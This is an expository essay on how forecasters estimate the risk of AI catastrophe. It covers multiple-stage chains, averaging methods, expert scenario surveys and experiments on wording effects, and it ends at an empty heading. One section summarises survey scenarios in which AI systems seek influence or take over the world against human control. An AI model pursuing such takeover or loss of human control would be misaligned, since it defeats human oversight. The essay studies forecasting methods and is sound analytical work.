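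Yudkowsky's main complaint is about conditional probabilities. Someone estimating Trump's chance of passing the fifth stage has to assume that he has already passed four, which would make him a much stronger candidate than he looked in advance. Yudkowsky, as quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), thinks Silver probably kept using his old picture of Trump. The wiki-style account *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver's low starting estimate may still have been reasonable. His mistake was to give Trump no more than a 50% chance at the next stage even after he had passed four.

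The objection has two other parts. First, people are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%, so each added step tends to lower the final estimate. For example, someone who knows nothing about the subject and answers 50% to every question would give the outcome a probability of 50% if asked directly, 12.5% if asked in three steps, and 1.6% if asked in six. Second, the chain may leave out some routes to the outcome.

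Carlsmith discusses all three worries in his report. He built the three-step version to test whether the number of steps matters, and its 4.6% is close to the original 5.1%. He concedes that this is weak evidence, because he had spent so long thinking in terms of six steps. He also points out that a short chain can make it easy to overlook how many things must go wrong. A forecaster asked directly about "AI takeover" may picture one vivid story and forget that systems must first exist, then be deployed, then defeat everyone who tries to stop them.

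A little survey evidence exists on the size of the effect. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates (2022), a health economist who posts as Froolow, put a version of Carlsmith's chain to 42 readers of forums and blogs where AI risk is a common topic. He asked about catastrophe if AGI is invented, with no deadline, and also asked for a direct estimate of the overall probability. The direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while the averages for the steps multiplied to 18.7%. Among the 14 self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Both gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would expect, but modest. Some of each may come from averaging before multiplying, as with the three invented forecasters, and people who answer both kinds of question in one survey may adjust one answer to fit the other.

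### Catastrophe by many routes

In Carlsmith's chain, catastrophe requires six things to happen, so humanity is safe if any one of them fails. Soares thinks this is backwards, because survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right, and failure at any of them could be enough for catastrophe. If survival requires five things to go right, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones did, the probability of survival is 0.8^5, or 33%. The risk of catastrophe is then 67%, even though none of the five estimates seems pessimistic.

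In an appendix, Carlsmith restates his chain in positive terms, estimating the chance that each step fails to happen, and again gets about 95% for avoiding catastrophe. This doesn't answer Soares's objection to the list of steps, because the restated chain uses the same list.

Carlsmith agrees that catastrophe could come without all six steps, which makes his 5% a lower bound. Someone might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that falls short of his definition of APS might still seek power. But he finds the six steps capture his main uncertainties, and says he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of them was false. He also argues that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen.

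The extra percentage point or two that Carlsmith allows for other routes implies a view of how likely catastrophe would be if a step failed, which can be checked step by step. His first step has a 35% chance of failing. If catastrophe were still 10% likely in that case, that alone would add 3.5 points to the total. Soares and Carlsmith could usefully compare their estimates of the risk if each step fails, because calling the risk disjunctive does not establish how probable the other routes are.

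A list of routes to an outcome can also make it look too likely, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. Ten routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one if they are independent. If they all depend on the same failure, the figure could be as low as 10%. Someone who never gives a route less than 10% can make almost anything look likely by thinking of more routes. Adding steps to a chain can likewise make almost anything look unlikely if no step is ever given more than 90%.

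### Steps that share a cause

Independence matters just as much in a chain. Suppose that there are two equally likely worlds. In one, governments are careless, and each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance. In the other, governments are careful, and each step has a 10% chance. Within either world the steps are independent. A forecaster who doesn't know which world she lives in gives each step an average of 50%, and if she multiplies these averages she gets

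0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

But the true chance of all three steps is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365,

almost three times as high.

The chain rule still works here if she uses the right conditional probabilities. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, she should be 90% sure that she lives in the careless world, so the second step has an 82% chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the second step also happens, she should be almost 99% sure, so the third has an 89% chance. Multiplying the three gives a 36.5% chance that all of them happen. Each step that comes true is evidence about the steps that follow, which is Yudkowsky's complaint about Silver.

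Carlsmith avoids this mistake by definition because he asks for conditional probabilities, but the instruction is hard to follow. His fifth step requires him to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, which is considerable evidence about how competent its governments are. His 40% is right only if he has fully accounted for that evidence. The superforecasters' 5% needs even more justification, because it implies that a world that failed to prevent the damage would nearly always contain it. They may have good reasons to think so, for instance that a disaster would finally make governments act.

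A shared cause doesn't always make the outcome more likely. In an example from Bates, the most likely way to build AGI is to copy a human brain, and a copied brain is easy to align. The arrival of AGI would then be evidence that alignment is easy, and a forecaster who ignored this connection would overestimate the risk.

### Does uncertainty make low risk more likely?

Bates wrote his essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. He claims that people overestimate the risk because they ignore how uncertain each step is. He borrowed his method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why humans have seen no aliens. For each of the six questions, a computer separately picks one respondent's answer at random, then multiplies the six answers together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products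 were below 3%, and he summarised all 5,000 as 1.6%.

Most of the products are low because one low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer can't raise it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

The arithmetic is right, but 1.6% is a typical value and not a mean. To be exact, it is a geometric mean of odds. Bates converted each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), averaged their logarithms, and converted the result back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 products was 9.65%, as the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* brings out. One participant also noticed that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least

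0.076 × 0.35 = 0.027

to the overall probability, so anyone who takes the simulation as a description of the worlds we might live in cannot hold that the overall probability is 1.6%.

An example that Bates offered in the discussion shows why a decision needs the mean of the probabilities. A buyer learns that an electrician called Smith wired some of the houses in her neighbourhood. A house wired by Smith has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and any other house has a 1% chance. Suppose there is an 18.4% chance that Smith wired hers. Most likely Smith did not, which would put her risk at 1%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 2.3%. But out of 1,000 buyers in her position, 184 have a Smith house and 92 of those houses burn down, along with eight of the other 816, for a total of 100 fires, or 10%. If her house is worth $200,000, a year's insurance is worth $20,000 to her on average,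 and an insurer who charged for a 1% or 2.3% risk would soon go bankrupt.

The mean is the right figure for the homeowner even though she owns only one house, because by the law of total probability it equals her credence that there will be a fire. The mean is also the right figure for a government deciding how much to spend now on preventing an AI catastrophe. A risk that is probably small is still a reason for concern if there is a fair chance that it is huge.

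Bates replies that both figures are summaries and that his main point is the spread. He is right that the spread can matter. If the buyer can look up who wired her house, she should do that before she buys expensive insurance or sells at a loss. Likewise, finding out early whether AI is easy to control would be very valuable.

It is less clear that his survey measures the relevant spread. One participant in the discussion imagined two respondents who both put the risk at 50%. The first thinks an actual coin toss will decide humanity's fate. The second thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy or nearly hopeless. Research could resolve the second respondent's uncertainty but not the first's. Because both give the same answer, the simulation treats them identically. It captures only disagreement between people, and turning that into a single probability is a pooling problem.

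The simulation also ignores any correlation between one person's answers. In the example of the careless and careful worlds, picking 90% or 10% at random for each of the three steps gives eight equally likely combinations. The mean of their products is 12.5%, the same figure the forecaster got by multiplying averages, and half of the products are below 1%. The true chance is 36.5%, so ignoring the shared cause removes most of the risk from the estimate. Using a typical value instead of the mean then removes most of what is left.

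Something similar seems to have happened with the real answers. According to Bates, five of his 42 respondents gave exactly one probability below 10%, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four, so ten people (24% of the sample) gave at least one low answer. If the same 19 low answers are assigned at random, as in the simulation, at least 37% of the chains contain one. If the answers were independent, we would also expect fewer than one person to give three or more low answers, but three people did. Bates thought this clustering was too weak to overturn his conclusion, though he calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" in his essay. When he removed extreme answers at another participant's suggestion, his estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

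### From a chain to a tree

A forecaster who suspects that one cause affects several steps can make that cause the first fork of a tree and estimate the later steps separately on each branch. Entrants in a contest that Open Philanthropy ran on AI risk built such a tree in May 2023, partly to cover catastrophes in which people never lose control of AI, such as a pandemic that someone engineers with its help. Their tree assumes that an AI catastrophe happens and then asks whether competition was intense, whether AI improved quickly, whether one system or several came out ahead, and whether the AI was misaligned. That makes 16 paths. The path with intense competition, fast improvement, one leading system and misalignment has a probability of

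0.60 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.126.

The chance of misalignment is 70% on this path but ranges from 50% to 80% elsewhere in the tree, because the entrants thought competition and speed would affect it. A single chain with one average figure for misalignment would not show this variation.

For each path they then estimated how likely the catastrophe was to involve loss of control, and whether humanity could recover. Before doing so, they used made-up figures to illustrate what was at stake for people deciding which dangers to work on. If the total probability of existential catastrophe was 10%, loss of control might account for eight of those ten percentage points, or for only five. Their actual estimates, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, were 5.7% for existential catastrophe through loss of control and 6.0% for existential catastrophe without it.

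The near tie depends heavily on the judgements about recovery. The entrants thought that catastrophes without loss of control were almost twice as likely as those with it (16.9% against 9.1%), but that humanity would fail to recover from only 36% of them, compared with 63% of catastrophes with loss of control. Halving the 36% would lower the estimate for existential catastrophe without loss of control to 3%. Every estimate of harm in the tree is also proportional to a figure from outside it, a 26% chance of any AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. The entrants derived that figure from public forecasts on the website Metaculus and a model of when AGI will arrive, and they admitted that they didn't know how the forecasters had reached their numbers.

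## Surveys and panels asked which scenario will come about

The contest entrants began by assuming that an AI catastrophe happens and then asked how. Three researchers had already put much the same question to people who study AI risk. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, describe a survey from August 2020. They invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, at organisations such as Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of five scenarios was the cause:

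- **Superintelligence.** A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- **Influence-seeking.** Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **Wrong targets.** AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence. Futures that fit either of the scenarios above don't count.
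- **War.** People fight a war that becomes an existential catastrophe only because of developments in AI.
- **Misuse.** Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, other than in such a war.

A sixth option, "other scenarios", covered everything else. The exclusions were meant to prevent double counting, but the authors later acknowledged that the scenarios still overlapped.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Although the five medians were close, hardly any of the researchers thought the scenarios were about equally likely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents assigned 10% or less to at least three of the options.

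Scenarios can have similar medians even when respondents disagree this much. Suppose three people each put 80% on a different one of three scenarios and 10% on each of the other two. Every scenario then has a median of 10%, and the medians sum to 30%. In the survey, the six medians sum to between 70% and 82.5%. The medians for the three takeover scenarios (superintelligence, influence-seeking and wrong targets) sum to at most 37.5%, but the median of respondents' totals for the three was 50%.

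The respondents were not confident in their answers either. Their median certainty was 2 on a scale from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for the certainty one has about a fair die.

### Where the 49% comes from

Averages avoid the trouble with medians, because they sum to 100% if each person's answers do. A later post on AI takeover, using a fuller version of the results, gives averages of 16%, 16% and 18% for the three takeover scenarios. But it gives their total as 49% instead of 50%, and explains that it added the answers together before averaging.

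That explanation can't be complete. When the same people answer every question, averaging their totals gives the same result as adding the averages. Rounding could account for the missing point, since 15.7%, 15.7% and 17.6% sum to 49% but round to 16%, 16% and 18%, which sum to 50%.

Rounding does not explain the post's remaining figures, 26% for war and misuse together and 25% for "other". Clarke and colleagues report that each of the five scenarios averaged between 15% and 18%, so war and misuse should total about 30% or more. The likely cause is missing answers, since respondents were told to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

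Two invented respondents show the effect. The first gives takeover 50%, war 30% and "other" 20%. The second has never thought much about war, leaves it blank, and gives takeover 60% and "other" 40%. Averaging each scenario over the people who answered it gives 55%, 30% and 30%, which sum to 115%. Counting the blank as zero would lower war to 15% and the sum to 100%, but it would treat someone with no opinion about war as someone who had ruled it out. The post's 26% is what remains of 100% after 49% and 25%, so it may have been calculated by subtraction. "About half" is a fair summary of the takeover share, which is not meaningful to the nearest percentage point.

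### A quarter for "other"

Respondents gave "Other" a higher median and average probability than any of the five named scenarios. On average, they assigned it a quarter of the risk, which would remain even if all five named scenarios were prevented. Some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up.

How bad this is depends on what the 25% contains. If it consists of ten unrelated scenarios with 2.5% each, the list already included the important ones. If most of it belongs to one scenario, the list left out the most likely one. According to the later post, at least a few of the descriptions were variations on the takeover scenarios, so the share for takeover in a broad sense is probably above 49%. The size of the 25% may also depend partly on which scenarios the list named, an effect that experimenters have measured in other settings.

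When people consider a new scenario, the share they give an old one can also fall without the old one becoming any less likely. In the survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their figure for superintelligence since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues note that these people may have come to think that something else would happen first.

All the figures assume that a catastrophe happens, like the hypothetical analyst's 71% for a race before the disaster. To get the probability of each scenario, we would have to multiply its figure by the overall probability of catastrophe, which the survey's published results don't include. For a researcher who gives superintelligence 16%, a catastrophe by that route is 8% likely if they put the overall risk at 50%, and 0.16% likely if they put it at 1%.

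Averaging the shares also gives researchers equal weight regardless of how high they put the total risk. Suppose one researcher puts the total risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% and attributes 80% of it to takeover, while another puts the total at 2% and attributes 20% of it to takeover. Their average share is 50%. But their average probability is 20.2% for a takeover catastrophe and 26% for any AI catastrophe, so takeover accounts for 78% of the average total risk.

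One reader inferred from the results that work on cooperation between states or companies was only about half as valuable as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke and colleagues doubted this inference, partly because better cooperation would probably make both war and takeover less likely. They preferred to compare specific projects, which fits the formula for setting priorities.

### Scenarios as a source of questions

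In the spring of 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop, AI Pathways, that used scenarios to look for policies worth forecasting. The roughly 20 participants were experts on AI or AI policy and forecasters who work with Metaculus. The institute, a nonprofit, had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI.

The organisers described four possible states of the world in 2030, based on two uncertainties. The first combined how fast AI would improve with whether one actor or many would lead. The second was whether companies and countries would cooperate or compete. Because the first combines speed with the number of leading actors, there is no obvious place for a future in which AI improves very fast and many actors keep up.

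Experts then listed the developments that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked them. For the top twenty or so, the participants looked for US government policies or agreements between companies that might affect them, and the organisers turned these into forecasting questions. The scenarios therefore served mainly to generate questions, and a forecaster could answer a question about a policy without estimating how likely any of the four scenarios was.

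The group that worked on the "Pause Perdures" scenario also wrote a story for it. OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025. A year later, terrorists use a comparable model to blackmail politicians in five countries, and the scandal leads to a treaty that bans training runs above a certain size. China signs because it is at least five years behind and needs access to chips. OpenAI did release GPT-5 in August 2025, but Chinese companies are far less than five years behind. The story is therefore already false, but a lasting pause could still come about in another way.

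In one conditional forecast about AI hardware controls, participants estimated the chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront in 2030. Their median was 51% under one policy and 68% under the other. The lower figure presumably goes with the stricter policy, since chip controls make it harder for newcomers to catch up. Metaculus counted an actor as being at the forefront if it had carried out a training run with at least about a tenth of the computing power used for the first transformative AI, which roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast therefore also depends on someone building such a system by 2030, because otherwise the forefront is undefined.

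A difference of 17 points is large, but on average only five or six people answered each question. The median of five answers is the third highest, so one person changing their mind can move it a lot. Metaculus rates the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that further thought or evidence could easily shift them. As with the invented treaty, governments that choose the policy may also differ from other governments in other ways.

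The workshop defined a "moderate catastrophe" in a way that anyone can check. A disaster, or several within 30 days, qualifies if it leads a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, such as a head of state or foreign minister, to express concern in public. But such officials comment on many things, so even a minor disaster could qualify. Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion in damage is harder to measure but much closer to what people worry about.

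### The LEAP panel and its three scenarios

Both of these groups were small and came largely from the community that already worries about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a much broader group. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had earlier run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, started the panel in June 2025 and surveys it every month. When the report came out that November, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

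The first survey included three scenarios for the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people.
- **Moderate progress.** AI is an effective collaborator.
- **Rapid progress.** AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains. It writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks.

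The scenarios describe what AI can do at reasonable cost, whether or not anyone uses it. The institute then asked what percent of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress".

The experts' answers averaged 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues generally report medians, but used averages here so that the three figures would sum to 100%, which avoids the problem with the medians in the 2020 survey.

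The first version of the report wrongly says that the average expert sees a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that progress will level off near where it is now. The experts had predicted how a panel would vote, not how likely each outcome was.

### From a share of votes to a probability

Two readers objected within days of publication. One compared the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted since 2025. Everyone will know by then, so the percentage will be close to 0 or 100. A person who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not might answer 100%, and one who thinks it is slightly less likely might answer 0%, even though they assign it almost the same probability. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is consistent with a 70% or a 90%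 chance of winning.

Progress in AI is less clear-cut than an eruption, so the panel will probably split. Write p for a forecaster's credence that the rapid scenario is the best match. Let a be the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it is the best match, and b the share who would choose it if it isn't. By the law of total probability, the share she should expect is

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b,

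and solving for p gives

p = (s − b) / (a − b).

If 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" when it holds and 5% when it doesn't, an expected share of 23% implies

p = (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.21.

Other assumptions about the voters give other answers:

| Would choose "rapid" if it holds | Would choose "rapid" if it doesn't | Probability that an expected share of 23% implies |
|---|---|---|
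| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 60% | 15% | 18% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The expected share equals the probability if every panellist will recognise the right scenario, or if the two kinds of error cancel out. If 90% choose "rapid" when it holds, the errors cancel when 3% choose it when it doesn't. Above 3%, the share overstates the probability, because the rapid scenario is unlikely and people can choose it by mistake in many more futures than they can miss it.

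The formula assumes that people answered with the average of the shares they thought possible, weighted by probability. A forecaster who accepts the assumptions in the second row of the table thinks there is a 79% chance that only 5% of the panel will choose "rapid" and a 21% chance that 90% will. She might reasonably answer 5%, the most likely result. Under squared error, which the institute uses, her best answer is the average, 23%. Under absolute error, it is the median, 5%. It seems unlikely that many panellists worked this out during a survey that took the typical expert 44 minutes.

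The report contains another 23% that people may confuse with this one. It is the share of experts whose median forecast is that AI will solve at least 90% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions, by 2030, so it isn't a probability either.

### The institute's defence and correction

Members of the institute defended the question but conceded that they had misreported the answers. They asked about votes because votes can be counted, while people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a forecast can't be scored until that is settled. One of the report's authors cited earlier work by other researchers, who had used people's answers about their peers as a substitute when the truth can't be determined.

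Ezra Karger, another author, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panellist who will say that progress is rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what the other panellists will say still gives useful information. One of the critics replied that a single number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. If he answers 50%, he may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it, or he may think that the panellists will choose at random.

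Karger also thought the error mattered little to the report as a whole, which had five main findings with several pieces of evidence for each. This is fair, and the critic agreed that the rest of the report still held. But few of the report's questions were about AI progress in general, and anyone who wants probabilities for scenarios will look first at this one.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and its public summary. Both now report that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but it doesn't show how people understood the question when they answered it. One superforecaster on the panel said that he had misread it. The authors had described it in two other ways, as the chance of the scenario and as the chance that panellists would choose it. They had also dropped a question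 about AI in schools from the analysis because so many people had misinterpreted it.

The people who misread the question may have given the more useful answer, since they stated their own credence in rapid progress. The 23% probably mixes credences and predicted shares in unknown proportions. It is good evidence that experts in mid-2025 thought rapid progress by 2030 was less likely than not, but it helps little in choosing between, say, 15% and 25%.

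The critic suggested splitting the question into three. For each scenario, forecasters would give their own probability that it will come about, the probability that it will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panellists they expect to choose it if it does come about. The institute could score the forecasts of the panel's most common choice for every scenario, and the forecasts of the share for the scenario that occurred. Readers would also get the forecasters' own probabilities for the scenarios, which they had lacked until then.

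### Nothing slower than "slow"

The other reader originally objected that the list had no option for a person who expects AI to stall, since even the slow scenario requires a good deal of progress. He put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. He pointed to the scenario's household robots, which Metaculus forecasters did not expect to be reliable and general until 2032.

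The words "best matching" logically resolve the complaint, because a world in which AI stalls is closer to slow progress than to moderate or rapid progress. It therefore counts as slow, and the three options cover every outcome. One of the report's authors made this point and added that some panellists had the opposite objection, because they thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

But this defence changes the meaning of the 28%, which now covers every future closer to the slow description than to the other two, including some with no progress at all and some with more than the description contains. The first version of the report called this a plateau "with few improvements in capabilities relative to today", which fits the slow scenario only if robots could already nearly load a dishwasher in 2025. The survey doesn't give the probability of a real stall.

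Panellists may also interpret "best matching" differently when progress is uneven. If AI surpasses every mathematician by 2030 but robots still can't reliably wash dishes, one panellist might call that rapid and another moderate, even though they agree on every fact. And respondents may take the list's lowest option, "slow", as a hint about how much progress is normal. Readers can't tell whether that happened here, because the institute published only one version of the question.

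Another question in the same survey was less affected by these problems. It asked for the probability that AI's impact on society by 2040 would reach each level of a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which a leading brand of windscreen wiper is a 5, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Experts gave a 15% chance to level 6 or below, so people who expected little from AI could express that view. The levels are still a matter of judgement, and they describe impact in 2040 rather than capability in 2030, so the answers can't replace the missing ones.

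### The surveys of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports on a survey from April and May. The panel was somewhat more impressed with AI than before. On Silver's scale, the average level experts expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among those who had answered both times, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

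The institute also asked when the rapid scenario would arrive. Its summary of the results gives no date for that, but gives dates for AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This time it asked for a probability, and it turned the vote into an event that either happens or doesn't by asking whether more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Panellists estimated the chance of that, and the year in which it would happen if it did.

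The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming that it comes, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It would be a mistake to say that experts give AGI even odds by 2050. If the medians are treated as one person's answers, the chance of agreement by 2050 is

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40,

and the chance reaches 50% only at some point between 2050 and 2065.

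By the same calculation, the chance of AGI by 2039 is 20%, which is hard to reconcile with the 23% for rapid progress by 2030. The rapid scenario seems harder to reach than AGI, since it includes physical tasks and compares AI with the best humans, yet the panel gave it a higher figure with a deadline nine years earlier. The panel had not become more pessimistic about AI between the two surveys. Part of the gap could come from comparing an average with a median, and part from the words "best matching", which let a future count as rapid without meeting the whole description, whereas AGI has to meet every condition. If the 23% is an expected share that includes some mistaken votes, the underlying probability is lower than 23%. The comparison is a good reason not to read the 23% as the chance that AI will be able to do everything the rapid scenario describes.

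The institute next used the scenarios as conditions. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which ran from 19 May to 10 June, panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. They did so once on the assumption that progress to 2030 is slow and once on the assumption that it is rapid. The median experts' answers were:

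| Catastrophe by the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the risks that the law of total probability calls for, and it is tempting to multiply them by the earlier 28% and 23%. Doing so shows which gaps matter. The published figures include no risk for moderate progress, but it presumably lies between the other two. If it is 2%, the total risk by 2100 is

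(0.28 × 0.02) + (0.49 × 0.02) + (0.23 × 0.10) = 0.038,

and if it is 10%, the total is 7.8%. Reading the 23% as a probability of 18%, and moving the other five points to slow progress, would lower either total by only 0.4 points. Even the 5% in the fourth row of the earlier table would lower it by only 1.4 points. The missing risk for moderate progress makes a difference of almost four points, so one more question to the panel would help more than settling the dispute about votes. Any such total would also mix medians with averages, and answers from 2025 with answers from 2026.

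Panellists also forecast less extreme harms under the same conditions. The median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The reported losses are easy to look up, but the institute can't score either forecast until somebody decides which condition came true. Suppose that in 2030, 40% of the panel choose moderate progress, 35% rapid and 25% slow. The institute could score every prediction about the vote exactly, but it would still need a rule for whether the $70 billion forecast counts.

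## Experiments on how wording and layout change the answer

The published question about LEAP's three scenarios had only one wording. Researchers can measure how much wording matters by randomly assigning people to different versions of a question. If the groups are large enough, a consistent difference between their answers can be attributed to the version they saw.

### Adding a cause

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations that year.

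The second outcome is the first with added detail, so it can't be more probable. The forecasters nevertheless gave it more than three times the probability. Two other pairs of questions had similar results:

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Respondents | Outcome alone | Outcome with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
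| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 245 students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, which give less weight to a few very high answers than ordinary averages do. The conjunction fallacy is rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely a break in relations would be after an invasion than to judge the chance of both, and that the higher probability of the first raises their answer for the second. The effect may be smaller for the oil question because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption will probably think of high prices without a reminder.

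The story of the Geneva treaty has the same structure. It includes a cyberattack to explain why the two governments negotiate, and this added detail makes the story less probable but may make it seem more probable. Estimating each step in a chain separately tends to cause the opposite error, an overall probability that is too low.

If 0.47% was a reasonable estimate for an invasion of Poland and a break in diplomatic relations together, then 0.14% was much too low for a break by any route. The individual forecasters can still fairly be defended. Each saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, and those reminded of Poland learned of a route to the outcome that others may have missed.

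People also make the error when they can see both questions. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 147 students with no training in statistics estimated what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack. They also estimated what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second figure was higher than the first for 65% of the students. Three changes to the questions reduced the share who made this error:

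| Version | Students | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Also estimate the percentage of men over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Estimate numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, and also estimate how many are over 55 | 360 | 11% |

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such biases disappear when problems are expressed as frequencies. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, by Collins, examines this claim. In the health survey, asking for a number of men greatly reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

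It is less clear that counting would help with scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman had much less success correcting answers to a problem about Linda, a fictional woman whose description suggests a political activist. Most people think she is more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, and neither an explicit argument nor the offer of a bet helped much. A scenario for 2035 is more like the Linda problem than the health survey, because there is only one 2035 to judge and the description is vivid. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that they designed their problems to produce errors, so 65% is no guide to how often people make such errors elsewhere.

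### Splitting an outcome into parts

The opposite of adding detail is to keep the outcome the same and name the ways it could come about. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. Write s(A) for the support for A. The judged probability of A, when B is the alternative, is

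P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A1 and A2 are separate outcomes that together make up A, then

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2).

In words: naming the parts of an outcome can add to its support, perhaps because people had overlooked some of them.

Suppose the analyst's support for a race is 5 and her support for "no race" is also 5. She gives a race 5/10, or 50%. Describing either option in more detail can change her answer, even though "race" still covers the same outcomes. If somebody describes the race as "a race with the American programme ahead in 2035, or a race with it level or behind", and her support for the two parts totals 7, her answer rises to 7/12, or 58%. If somebody instead splits "no race" into a treaty, a war, a long stall in the technology and everything else, its support might rise to 8, and her answer for the race would fall to 5/13, or 38%.

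The theory also predicts that people who judge several scenarios one at a time will often give probabilities that sum to more than 100%. Suppose three scenarios each have a support of 4, but any two of them lumped together as "something else" have a support of only 6 instead of 8. Each scenario then gets 4/(4+6), or 40%, and the total is 120%. A form that requires the answers to sum to 100% removes the excess but may still give too large a share to the scenarios described in the most detail.

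An older experiment by Tversky and Kahneman illustrates how strongly a description can affect what comes to mind. They asked 52 people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they expected in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. Another 53 people estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7. Every word in the first group also belongs to the second, but words ending in "ing" are much easier to think of.

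Support theory's formula implies that when there are only two alternatives, their judged probabilities must sum to 100%. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 100%. So although splitting an outcome can distort an answer, the formula is not dependable enough to correct the distortion.

### Equal shares as a starting point

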